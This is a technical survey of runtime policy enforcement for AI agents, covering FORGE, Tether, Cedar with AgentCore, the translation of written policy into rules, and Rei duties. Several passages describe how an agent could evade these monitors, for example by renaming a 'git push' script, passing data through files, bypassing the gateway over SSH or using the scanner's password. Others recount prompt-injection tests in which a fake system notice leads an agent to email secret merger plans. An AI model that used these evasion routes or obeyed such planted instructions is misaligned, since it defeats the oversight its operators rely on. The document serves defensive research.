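Recursion lets a short rule cover chains of any length. Cedar, a language for access rules, evaluates a request by its attributes and cannot follow such a chain. A general-purpose programming language could, but a program may run forever, and a monitor that never finished would leave the agent stuck. Datalog programs always finish, in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of facts.

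Rules may also contain "not". The engine treats "not Open(db-12)" as true if it cannot derive Open(db-12), which is Reiter's closed-world convention. Unrestricted negation would permit paradoxes, such as a rule that a server is open if it is not open. FORGE therefore requires *stratified* negation, meaning the engine must be able to work out a property completely before any rule uses its negation.

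If the rules derive a denial for an action, the action is blocked, even if they also derive a permission. If they derive only a permission, the action goes through. If they derive neither, the policy's default applies. The original version always blocked an action that no rule allowed.

### R2 needs a history

R2, which bars an agent from certifying its own fix, looks like this in Datalog:

```
Applied(p, f) :- FixResult(e, f), DoneBy(e, p).
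Deny(a) :- Certify(a, f), Caller(p), Applied(p, f).
```

Agent p applied fix f if p produced an event e that is the result of f. The monitor denies a request to certify f if the caller applied f. The request names only the fix and the caller, so the engine must determine from the history who applied the fix.

There is a gap in this version, because FORGE's verdict depends only on the backward slice. Suppose an agent applies a fix, and later certifies it in a new session that has no link to the old one. The fix is then missing from the slice, so the engine cannot derive Applied and does not deny the request. The company can close the gap by asking for evidence that somebody else did the work:

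```
Allow(a) :- Certify(a, f), Caller(p), Applied(q, f), p != q.
```

If the default is "deny", a session without a record of the fix cannot certify it. The company should also keep the denial rule, in case two agents worked on the same fix and one of them tries to certify it.

### R1 and the missing fact

A policy author could write R1, the limit to servers open for change, in two ways. One keeps a list of frozen servers and sets the default to "allow":

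```
Deny(a) :- Fix(a, s), Frozen(s).
```

The other keeps a list of open servers and sets the default to "deny":

```
Allow(a) :- Fix(a, s), Open(s).
```

As long as the records are complete, the two policies give the same verdicts. They differ when a record is missing:

| Record for db-12 | Deny if frozen | Allow only if open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Blocked | Blocked |
| Open | Allowed | Allowed |
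| None | Allowed | Blocked |

If an administrator freezes db-12 by telephone and forgets to record the freeze, the engine can derive neither Frozen(db-12) nor Open(db-12), so no rule applies and the outcome depends on the default. The missing fact removes a prohibition under the first policy and a permission under the second. The open list protects db-12 only if nobody had listed it as open before the call.

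A company that prefers a default of "allow" could write the open list as a denial:

```
Deny(a) :- Fix(a, s), not Open(s).
```

This blocks the fix on db-12, but it fails if the call leaves the server field empty, which some tools treat as "all servers". No value of s then matches Fix(a, s), so the rule never applies. Palumbo and colleagues had the same problem in a policy that checks where an agent sends data. Their rule denied risky actions with an untrusted destination but would have allowed those with an empty destination field, so they added another rule to deny them. With the permission rule and a default of "deny", R1 needs no such addition.

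### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Sometimes every action in a run passes its own check, but the run as a whole still breaks a rule. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, give two examples, neither of which involves an attacker. In the first, an agent that divides up capacity on a 5G mobile network repeatedly takes a little from the part reserved for the emergency services. Each change passes the local checks, but together they make the network miss its deadline for restoring that service. In the second, an agent in a hospital speeds up several discharges. Each is justified, but together they violate a requirement on how long patients must stay under observation overall.

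The hardening agent could do something similar. Suppose three of the 40 servers hold copies of the same database. The agent may restart any one of them after a fix, but if it restarts all three at once, the database goes down.

FORGE can prevent some violations of this kind because its rules cover the history of an action. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with a coding assistant that is allowed to edit files and publish the result with the command "git push", but must not publish unchecked code. The policy therefore denies a push unless every edit has been followed by a security scan that passed. In their example, the assistant adds a search function with a flaw that would let attackers send commands to the database. It runs the ordinary tests, which pass, and tries to publish. FORGE blocks the push and suggests a scan, which finds the flaw. The assistant repairs it, and the push goes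 through once the remaining checks have passed. A scan before the edit would not have satisfied the policy, because the scan has to come after the edit in the event graph.

Another rule adds up the size of all unscanned edits and blocks further editing when the total exceeds 1,000 lines. A similar rule could count the database servers that are restarting. But if separate agents restart them in unconnected sessions, each agent's backward slice contains only its own restarts, so the count is too low. The company would need to send all restarts through one coordinating agent, or give the engine a separate list of servers that are down.

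The original version of FORGE had no built-in way to express a limit such as five calls per minute, so rule writers had to keep track of the time window themselves. The 5G example depends on such a window. Rules written by hand also catch only the combinations that their writers foresaw, so Lotfi and colleagues want monitors to take these rules from the standards that govern a system. Their paper describes the problem but does not offer a tested solution.

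### What FORGE guarantees

Palumbo and colleagues state the guarantee as a property of the finished event graph G under a policy P:

G ⊨ P ⇔ P(a, slice(a, Gₐ)) = ALLOW for every action a in G

Here Gₐ is the graph just before action a. In words, the policy allowed every action that took place, given what had led to it. This holds however the model behaves, because an action can take place only after the monitor has allowed it. It does depend on three assumptions.

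The monitor must intercept every action, but an agent that can run arbitrary code may pass information to another agent through a file or a network connection, and FORGE then has no edge between them. The push rule identifies a push by the words "git push" in the command, so an agent could evade it by writing those words into a script and running the script under another name.

The facts must also be true. The push rule relies on the scanner, so any flaw the scanner misses gets pushed with the code. In some policies, a language model supplies the facts. Palumbo and colleagues describe a personal assistant with four agents, one of which has access to details of the user's private life. When the agent that deals with the user's manager asks about free time, the reply is allowed to say when the user is busy but not why. A simple text search cannot check this reliably, so the rule calls a model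 to look for reasons such as a doctor's appointment. If the model misses one, the rule lets the reply through. Such a rule is not strictly symbolic, because its result depends on a model.

Finally, FORGE would enforce a mistaken policy as reliably as a correct one, so the policy itself must be right. An early policy for an airline's customer service agent denied every cancellation for which the customer gave "accidental booking" as the reason. It was later corrected, because such a customer may still cancel a business class ticket, or any ticket within 24 hours of booking.

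### What the tests found

The rule on secrets and untrusted text worked in a small test. Palumbo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini access to a company's files and asked it to summarise a supplier's conflicts of interest. The supplier's file contained a fake system notice, supposedly approved by the head of security, with instructions to email secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". When only the prompt forbade such emails, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. With FORGE, the agent tried to send them six times in five runs, and FORGE blocked every attempt. FORGE still allowed the agent to email a report to a colleague.

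A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads while doing office work, banking or travel planning. The agent ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The test compared FORGE's own policy with one from FIDES, an earlier system that also labels information as untrusted or confidential. In the runs below, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which by itself reduces successful attacks.

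| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |

The FIDES policy is so restrictive because it applies to the conversation as a whole. Once the agent has read an untrusted document, it can no longer take any action with consequences, even if the user asked for it. FORGE's policy instead traces where each argument of a call came from. If the user typed an email address, the agent may write to it even after reading something untrusted.

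A user may ask the agent to delete the largest file without naming it, so the policy finds the largest file in the directory listing and compares it with the agent's choice. But if the agent deletes that file and lists the directory again, another file is now the largest, and this check alone would let the agent delete that one too. An additional rule therefore blocks the deletion if any listing in the conversation shows a different file as the largest.

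AgentDojo counted 43 successful attacks in 4,745 attacked runs under FORGE's policy. In 33 of them, FORGE blocked every harmful call, but the benchmark counts an attempted call as a success. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involved no tool call for the monitor to block.

The loss of useful work is a bigger problem. Without any attack, FORGE's policy reduced the share of completed tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. After a refusal, the agent rarely found another way to finish the task, completing only 36 of 151 such runs. The customer service tests suggest that newer models may do better.

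Those tests used τ²-Bench, in which a model plays the customer of an airline or a shop. The first version of the paper reported that FORGE raised the success rate from 48% to 93%, but on only six tasks that Palumbo and colleagues had chosen to provoke violations. They later ran all 164 airline and retail tasks four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Overall success rose from about 75% to 81% in the airline tasks and from 86% to 87% in the retail tasks. The gains came from the combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something. Success in those rose from 39% to 70% for airline tasks and from 74% to 82% for retail tasks, and it hardly changed in the rest. Agents also recovered well in these tests, completing 160 of the 199 runs in which FORGE had refused a call.

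Task success is only a rough measure of compliance, because the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the database. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, agents looked up product data before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs still received full marks. The FORGE policies were also incomplete, because they left out both companies' requirement that the agent make one tool call at a time. With FORGE running, agents broke this rule in 34% of airline turns that contained a tool call, about as often as without FORGE.

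The last case tests approvals among several agents. MALADE is a group of five agents that assess whether a drug causes a given side effect. One of them looks up drug labels at the US Food and Drug Administration, and the policy requires it to get a supervisor's approval first. Without FORGE, it made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, it made none, and all the answers were correct either way. But the refusal message included an instruction to keep asking until approval was given. The test shows that FORGE can make the agent get approval before it queries. For that approval to be a real check, a company also needs a supervisor who can refuse a request and keep refusing when asked again.

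Most of the extra time comes from refusals, since the agent has to read the reason and try again. In MALADE, the average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds (13%). In AgentDojo, the mean rose by 30% but the median by only 6%, so a minority of runs account for most of the delay. Delays of this size would hardly matter for a hardening agent that works overnight.

### Tether: watching what a command does

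FORGE evaluates an action by its name and arguments. This works well for a tool such as "send email", but a hardening agent mostly runs shell commands, and a single command can start a script that reads ten files and contacts a server. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper published in November, addresses this by running the command before evaluating it.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or use the network. A proxy holds back any network requests. Tether translates the system calls into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks these against the policy. As in FORGE, a denial overrides a permission, and a default applies if no rule matches. If the policy allows everything,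 Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Tether also keeps a security label for every file. In one example from the paper, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. The label would carry over even if the agent copied the inventory through several temporary files first.

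System calls don't show exactly which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the written file as if it contained data from the first. This can block harmless work. For example, a text search through all folders opens every file, including secret ones, even if the agent never looks at their contents.

The policy language is part of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues used it to prove seven properties of their 24-rule policy for runs of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. FORGE guarantees that each action obeys the rules, and proofs like these show that the rules together achieve their purpose. But the proofs concern abstract actions, so secret data may still get out if Tether misreads a system call. Sistla and colleagues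 looked for such errors with random tests and an AI attacker. The attacker succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs.

They then replayed recorded runs of coding and administration agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code in which a second model reviews commands. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave Auto Mode Tether's policy as text, it stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

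The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, and Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. They left out attacks that can be recognised only by understanding the content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. They also left out runs with database operations or background processes, which Tether can block but not yet trace in detail.

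This last restriction would often affect the hardening agent, because many fixes require restarting a service, and services are background processes. Most fixes also change protected system files, and unrequested changes to such files caused 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms. The company would have to exempt the files that each fix is supposed to change. It would also have to install Tether on all 40 servers. If the agent worked from a central machine over SSH, a copy of Tether on that machine would record an encrypted connection to web-07 but not what the agent changed on web-07.

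## Access rules in Cedar, and translating written policy into them

FORGE uses Datalog because its rules have to follow chains of events. Many access rules concern only a single request, and a simpler language is enough for these. Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, is deliberately limited to rules of this kind. This limit makes it possible for a program to prove facts about a whole set of Cedar policies, such as that they will never allow a certain kind of request.

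In *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), a request has four parts. The *principal* is the person or program making the request, the *action* is the requested operation, and the *resource* is the thing the operation would act on. The *context* holds further facts, such as the time of day or the arguments of a tool call. Principals and resources can have attributes, such as a file's owner, and can belong to groups.

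Each policy starts with "permit" or "forbid", followed by the requests it covers and any conditions. If P(r) is the set of permit policies that match request r, and F(r) the set of forbid policies that match it, then

Cedar allows r ⇔ P(r) ≠ ∅ and F(r) = ∅

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and one matching forbid policy overrides any number of permits. Policies cannot change data or run open-ended loops, so every evaluation finishes and the order of the policies does not affect the result. Cutler and colleagues proved Cedar's main properties in Lean and found several bugs in the process.

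### R3 in Cedar

R3, which lets only the scanner write scan results, takes one policy:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"scanner",
  action == Action::"WriteResult",
  resource in Folder::"scan-results"
);
```

Under this policy alone, the hardening agent cannot write results, because nothing permits it. But somebody may later add a policy that lets administrators do anything, and the agent has administrator rights. A second policy guards against that:

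```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"WriteResult",
  resource in Folder::"scan-results"
)
unless { principal in Role::"scanner" };
```

The "unless" clause exempts the scanner from the prohibition but gives it no permission, so the company needs both policies.

Both depend on the principal being identified correctly. R3 restricts a program, but most login systems identify accounts. If the agent starts the scanner under its own account, the principal is the agent, and Cedar refuses the scanner's results. If the scanner has a separate account but the agent can read its password, the agent can use it to write any results.

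### Supplying the history for R2

A request to certify a fix does not show who applied it, so FORGE looks this up in the history. Cedar receives only the request and the data supplied with it, and always gives the same answer for the same input. No Cedar policy can therefore apply R2 correctly unless the data include who applied the fix.

The software around Cedar can supply the missing fact. For example, it can store with each fix the name of the agent that applied it:

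```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Certify", resource)
when { resource.appliedBy == principal };
```

This works until a record lacks the "appliedBy" attribute. Reading a missing attribute causes an error, and Cedar leaves a policy that causes an error out of the decision, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes. The prohibition then disappears, and a general permission to certify fixes would let the request through. The company can reverse the condition:

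```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Certify", resource)
unless { resource has appliedBy && resource.appliedBy != principal };
```

Now a missing record leads to a refusal. Cedar's validator checks policies against a schema, which describes the data. It would flag the first version if the schema lists "appliedBy" as optional. If the schema lists "appliedBy" as always present, the validator accepts the policy, but that check is valid only if the data matches the schema.

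The name is stored with the fix, so the rule still works when the agent opens a new session. The simplest FORGE version of R2 failed in that case. But a component outside the agent has to write the name, because otherwise the agent could enter someone else's.

### What the analysis can prove

Cedar's limits allow a compiler to translate policies into logical formulas. A program called an SMT solver then searches for values that make a formula true. To compare an old policy set A with a new one B, the solver looks for a request r and stored data d such that

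A(r, d) ≠ B(r, d)

If the solver finds a pair, the policy author gets a concrete example of how the two sets differ. If it proves that no such pair exists, the two sets agree on every possible request, which testing could not show. Encoding and solving took 75 milliseconds on average for Cutler and colleagues' example policies. In one example, a developer tidies up the rules of a to-do list application that lets interns view their lists but not create new ones. The solver finds that after the change, interns can no longer view their lists.

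AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives further examples. The analysis can find a policy that never applies because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", or a prohibition that cancels a permission entirely. It can also show that a change does the opposite of what was intended. In one example, a policy excludes limited-edition products from a discount, and the revised policy excludes them only in orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 of them now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter.

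For R3, the company could compare its policies with and without the prohibition above. If the two sets allow the same requests, no other policy lets anyone except the scanner write results. The proof covers every request that reaches Cedar, but not a shell command that edits the results file directly or a mistake in the list of programs that hold the scanner role.

### AgentCore Policy

AWS applies Cedar to agents through Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a feature of its service for running agents that became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The Gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, checks each call against the policies. The principal is the logged-in user, the action is the tool, and the context contains the arguments. The arguments need checking because they come from the model, which cannot alter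 the login token that identifies the user. The Gateway also hides from the model any tool that the policies would always refuse.

Once a company attaches a set of policies, the Gateway refuses every call that none of them permits, but only in ENFORCE mode, which is the default. In LOG_ONLY mode, the Gateway records each decision without acting on it, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains. A company can also set a single policy to LOG_ONLY and count how many decisions it would have changed, which is a sensible way to introduce a rule. An auditor therefore needs to know which mode was active during the run as well as what the policies were. A changed policy takes a few seconds to come into force, so if R1's list of open servers is part of a policy, a fix on db-12 could still get through just after an operator closes that server.

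Like any monitor, the Gateway checks only the calls that go through it, so a hardening agent with its own SSH connection to the servers would bypass it.

AWS has since added conditions that Cedar alone cannot express. Since June 2026, policies can use scores from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). In August, AWS open-sourced Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier tool calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Dogwood could enforce R2 without an "appliedBy" attribute, but only within a single session, because its rules can refer only to the current session's history.

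### How much of a written policy can become rules

A requirement has to be definite enough to check before anyone can translate it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents and found that 85% lack verifiable requirements. In 61% of the benchmarks, the agent gets no security or safety requirements. One of these expects agents to refuse to forge a passport but never tells them to put safety before the user's wishes. Another 24% state only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven benchmarks (9%) have verifiable requirements, and the remaining five were unclear.

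This shows what researchers test, which may differ from what companies write in their policies. A security baseline is far more specific than "anything unsafe", which gives a compliance agent a better starting point.

Hong and colleagues then examined three sets of requirements. Two came with benchmarks, one for an airline's customer service agent and one for a car's voice assistant. The third was for MedAgentBench, which tests an agent that works with medical records. That benchmark has no safety policy, so they had language models write one with 88 requirements. They set aside statements that were not requirements on the agent or that the agent could not act on, then judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each of the rest.

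| Agent | Enforceable requirements |
|---|---|
| Airline service | 42 of 51 |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |
| Total | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Simple methods were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. Most of these methods checked the arguments of a single call, such as whether the ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Only five requirements needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information. This suggests that Cedar would cover much of what such companies need, and that FORGE's event graph would be useful for the few remaining requirements.

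The other 26% are of four kinds. Some govern tone, such as a rule that a medical assistant stay neutral. Some forbid the agent to make things up. Some set the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The rest require common sense. For example, an agent that may offer compensation only if the customer "explicitly" asks for it has to decide what counts as asking. A company could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but that rule would turn away many customers with valid requests. R4 would not be among the 26%, because its steps are tool calls, which a monitor can observe.

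The share depends a good deal on the medical policy, which accounts for 23 of the 33 unenforceable requirements. In the two policies written by people, 59 of 69 requirements (86%) were enforceable.

Hong and colleagues also measured whether the checks got in the way of the agents' work:

| Agent and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
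|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, agents broke none of the enforced rules, because the software refused every call that would have broken one. Task completion rose in all four cases, but only the last two gains were statistically significant. The airline test had just 50 tasks, and GPT-5's gain there was a single task. Completion probably rose because agents recovered after a refusal, as they did in FORGE's customer service tests.

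The zero depends on the model entering the requester's own user ID. To check who owns a ticket, the researchers added a "user ID" argument to the cancellation tool, and the model fills it in. If the model enters the owner's ID when someone else makes the request, the check passes. Taking the identity from a login token, as AgentCore does, closes this gap.

### From a document to Cedar

Writing rules by hand is slow. Hong and colleagues implemented only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, partly because some of the others needed a medical expert. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate the same policy into Cedar.

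Ordinary code first builds a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the agent's prompt and the policy document, and drafts the rules. Cedar's software then checks the draft for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, rules that can have no effect and rules that contradict each other. If it finds any, Gemini 3 Pro gets the error messages and up to three more attempts. Finally, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text and scores them, then reviews that judgment in a second pass. Any criticism goes back to Gemini 3 Pro.

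Mondl and colleagues tested the result by replaying recorded runs of the medical agent and counting how many the rules would have blocked. The recordings cover three set-ups from the earlier study, in which the agent made general web requests, used a dedicated tool for each operation, or used dedicated tools with the 23 hand-written checks. In the adversarial runs, a simulated user tries to make the agent break a rule.

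| Recorded runs | Blocked, all runs | Blocked, runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary, dedicated tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary, with hand-written checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial, web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial, dedicated tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial, with hand-written checks | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

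Mondl and colleagues take the blocks in the runs with hand-written checks as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, which is one possible explanation. But in the ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even though nobody was trying to break a rule. A one-line policy against all changes would have scored slightly higher. Many of the blocks may be correct, since the document requires the user to confirm each change and the recorded agents often failed to get that confirmation. The test cannot show how many, because it measured only coverage, not whether the agent could still do its job.

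The coverage is also hard to verify because the paper gives no count of the requirements covered. Its appendix contains 39 prohibitions. Of these, 19 cite the policy document, which has 56 bullet points, and they draw on 17 of its clauses. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed most or all of the other 20 from the earlier study's code to make the comparison fair.

Cedar's lack of memory causes the same difficulty here as in R2. Many of the medical rules depend on earlier events, so a separate program reads the history and passes facts to Cedar, such as whether the user has confirmed the change. The program finds some of these facts by searching for words. For example, it treats an order as urgent at the user's request if an earlier message contains a term such as "asap" or "right away". Facts found this way may be wrong, even though Cedar applies its rules to them exactly.

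### Consistent rules with the wrong meaning

A formal check can establish that rules are consistent with each other, but not that they match the written document, because it has no formal version of the document to compare them with. For example, in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar policy beneath it contains the condition "amount < 500", which excludes a refund of exactly $500. A consistency check would not catch this mismatch, because the policy is valid and contains no contradiction.

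The Cedar version of the medical rules departs further from the written document. The document says the agent should stop after a tool error, report the failure and propose safe next steps. The Cedar version forbids every tool call as long as the last one failed, including a call to check whether the failed change went through. It omits the duty to report because permit and forbid rules cannot express duties. Another clause in the document requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar version replaces this with a limit of 50 entries per query, a number that is not in the document.

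A rule from the policy forbids giving a medical order the priority "stat" (immediate) unless the user has asked for urgency, and a rule from the earlier study's code forbids every priority except "stat". Under both rules, a doctor who wants a routine test can get it only if the agent leaves the priority blank. The rules are still logically consistent, because some orders satisfy both.

The set also begins with a policy that permits everything, so Cedar no longer denies calls by default. Whether a missing fact blocks a call then depends on how each prohibition is worded. For example, two of the rules check whether the user has confirmed a change. If the history is missing altogether, one blocks the change and the other doesn't apply.

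*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap by checking the rules against separately stated safety requirements. A model drafts the policies, and a solver looks for any case in which they would allow a requirement to be violated. A policy set goes into use only if the solver finds no such case and an administrator approves it. This can catch a rule that is consistent but too weak. Somebody still has to state the safety requirements correctly, though a short list of them is easier to review than a full policy.

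AWS also offers to translate written policy, but it leaves the final judgment to people. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that validation does not confirm that a policy means what its author intended. The tool returns each rule next to the sentence it came from so that the document's owner can compare them. It also sets aside sentences it can't translate, such as a ban on transfers at weekends, because Dogwood can't look up the day of the week. Much of the advice is about the original text. For example, "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account, so a person or tool translating it has to guess which is meant.

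### Guard code and data shapes

A company can also translate its written policy into ordinary code. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) compile a policy document into guard code for each tool, which runs before every call to that tool. Ordinary code can express conditions that Cedar cannot, but it is much harder to analyse, so the company gives up proofs such as the one for R3. Zwerdling and colleagues tested the method on airline customer service and call the results encouraging but preliminary.

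*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translates policies into SHACL, a standard language for checking data stored as a graph. A SHACL rule, called a shape, might require every record of a fix to link to at least one snapshot. Shapes find violations in stored records, so they suit auditing better than deciding whether to allow a tool call. In PolicyKG, an obligation becomes a shape that requires at least one link of a certain kind, a prohibition becomes a shape that allows none, and a permission becomes a note that is not enforced.

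The system first labels each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or none of these. A model then rewrites the sentence as a logical formula, which fixed code turns into a shape. On the Asian Institute of Technology's policies, which contain 443 rules in 81 pages, 86.9% of the labels were correct. The model produced no usable formula for 92 rules (20.8%), mostly because the sentences were long or contained lists. The system had to translate those rules directly into shapes. On a sample of 69 shapes, its F1 score was 0.866, where 1 would mean it produced every correct shape and no wrong ones.

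These figures apply to one university's style of writing. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the labelling score fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and the score for permissions was only 0.038. Leases often grant permission with the words "shall be entitled to", while the university's policies use "shall" for obligations.

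## Duties, waivers and conflicts between rules

The Cedar translation of the medical policy left out the duty to report a failed tool call, because Cedar cannot express duties. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that most policy languages now in use have this shortcoming, including Cedar, Rego and XACML, an older standard for access rules. All three can determine whether an agent may install software on a server. But the paper argues that none can properly express that the agent must then notify the chief information security officer, or that some circumstance releases it from that duty. Their proposed system, AgenticRei, uses deontic logic, the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required.

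The claim needs some qualification, because XACML does have obligations. A 2012 mailing-list thread, *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, quotes a draft of the standard under which the enforcing software must refuse access unless it can discharge every obligation attached to the decision. This works for a log entry written at the moment of access, but not for a duty that falls due an hour later. Another message in the thread points out that the component that makes the decision receives no report of whether anyone met the obligation. Joshi and colleagues object mainly to this lack of tracking. They also know of no production engine that attaches duties to permissions as theirs does, whereas *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes the enforcement of duties as mature in software that controls how companies use each other's data.

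### Four kinds of rule

AgenticRei's policies are in Rei, a language that Kagal, Finin and Joshi (2003), in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, designed for buildings full of wireless devices. It has four kinds of rule:

- A *permission* allows an agent to perform an action.
- A *prohibition* forbids it.
- A duty, which Rei calls an *obligation*, requires it.
- A waiver, which Rei calls a *dispensation*, releases the agent from a duty.

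Deontic logic usually defines the first three in terms of each other. In the notation of *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), Oα means that α is obligatory and Pα that α is permitted:

Oα ≡ ¬P¬α

The agent must report a failure exactly when it is not permitted to leave the failure unreported. A prohibition of α is a duty not to do α, written O¬α. On this reading, a waiver is permission not to report, so an agent that reports anyway has done nothing wrong.

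The same paper separates duties to achieve something, such as sending a report, which one act can fulfil, from duties to maintain something, such as keeping the logging service running, which one lapse can break. It also describes compensatory duties, which arise when somebody breaks an earlier duty. Rei's version is the *sanction*. Kagal's *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0* defines it as an action, a new duty or a new prohibition that takes effect if the agent fails to meet the original duty. A sanction on a hardening agent could withdraw its permission to make further fixes, since a fine would have little effect.

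### Which rule wins

In Rei, a policy author can settle conflicts by ranking one named rule above another, or one whole policy above another. The author can also give precedence to a kind of rule. Positive precedence makes permissions and duties override prohibitions and waivers, and negative precedence does the reverse. Another setting determines whether the engine applies precedence or rankings first.

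An example from Joshi and colleagues shows why a single precedence rule is not enough. A payments agent may not make high-value payments on its own, but approval from the treasury lifts the ban. An approved payment creates a duty to file a report with the US authorities, and a waiver removes that duty for exempt customers. The permission must override the prohibition, and the waiver must override the duty. Positive precedence would let the duty override the waiver, and negative precedence would let the prohibition override the treasury's approval. The policy therefore ranks each pair of conflicting rules separately.

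A Cedar author can make an exception to a ban by adding an "unless" clause to it, as in the policy for R3. Joshi and colleagues therefore go too far when they call this kind of override inexpressible in engines such as Cedar, where a ban always takes precedence. In Cedar, though, somebody has to edit the ban for every exception, while in Rei another department can write the exception as a separate rule and rank it higher. Rei's approach is convenient in a large organisation, but nobody can tell from the ban alone whether it still applies.

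AgenticRei can also apply a rule to a class of things. A ban on reading health information covers treatment plans as soon as somebody declares them a type of health information. Joshi and colleagues present this as an advantage because the rule stays the same. *Subjects, Not Authors* counts it as a risk because anyone who can edit the list of types can change what the agent may do without editing a rule.

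### From a tool call to a verdict

AgenticRei intercepts tool calls and messages to other agents after the harness checks their format and before they take effect. It reduces each one to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "hardening agent, install software, web-07". The RDFox reasoning engine compares these with the policy and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny", along with any duties the permitted action creates. If the call goes ahead, AgenticRei adds the duty's text to the result the model receives. An "obligation manager" outside the model records the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes.

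AgenticRei logs the rule that applied to each decision and a hash of the policy, so an auditor can tell which version of the policy was in force, but the log has no seal to reveal tampering.

The only evidence for all this is a demonstration in which Joshi and colleagues built a prototype and worked through five example policies. A decision took less than 10 milliseconds on one machine. The prototype simulates checking credentials such as the treasury's approval, and work to connect it to production agent software is still under way. The paper does not test how often a model fulfils a duty after receiving its text, which is what a company would most want to know.

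### R6 as a duty with a waiver

In simplified Rei, R6 needs four rules, one in each block below. The word "a" means "is a":

```
:ReportDuty a deontic:Obligation ;
  deontic:actor :HardeningAgent ;
  deontic:action :ReportFailedRollback ;
  deontic:obligedTo :SecurityOfficer ;
  deontic:startingConstraint :RollbackFailed ;
  deontic:endingConstraint :OneHourPassed .

:IncidentWaiver a deontic:Dispensation ;
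  deontic:actor :HardeningAgent ;
  deontic:action :ReportFailedRollback ;
  deontic:constraint :IncidentDeclared .

:WaiverFirst a metapolicy:RulePriority ;
  metapolicy:greaterPriority :IncidentWaiver ;
  metapolicy:lesserPriority :ReportDuty .

:MayReport a deontic:Permission ;
  deontic:actor :HardeningAgent ;
  deontic:action :ReportFailedRollback .
```

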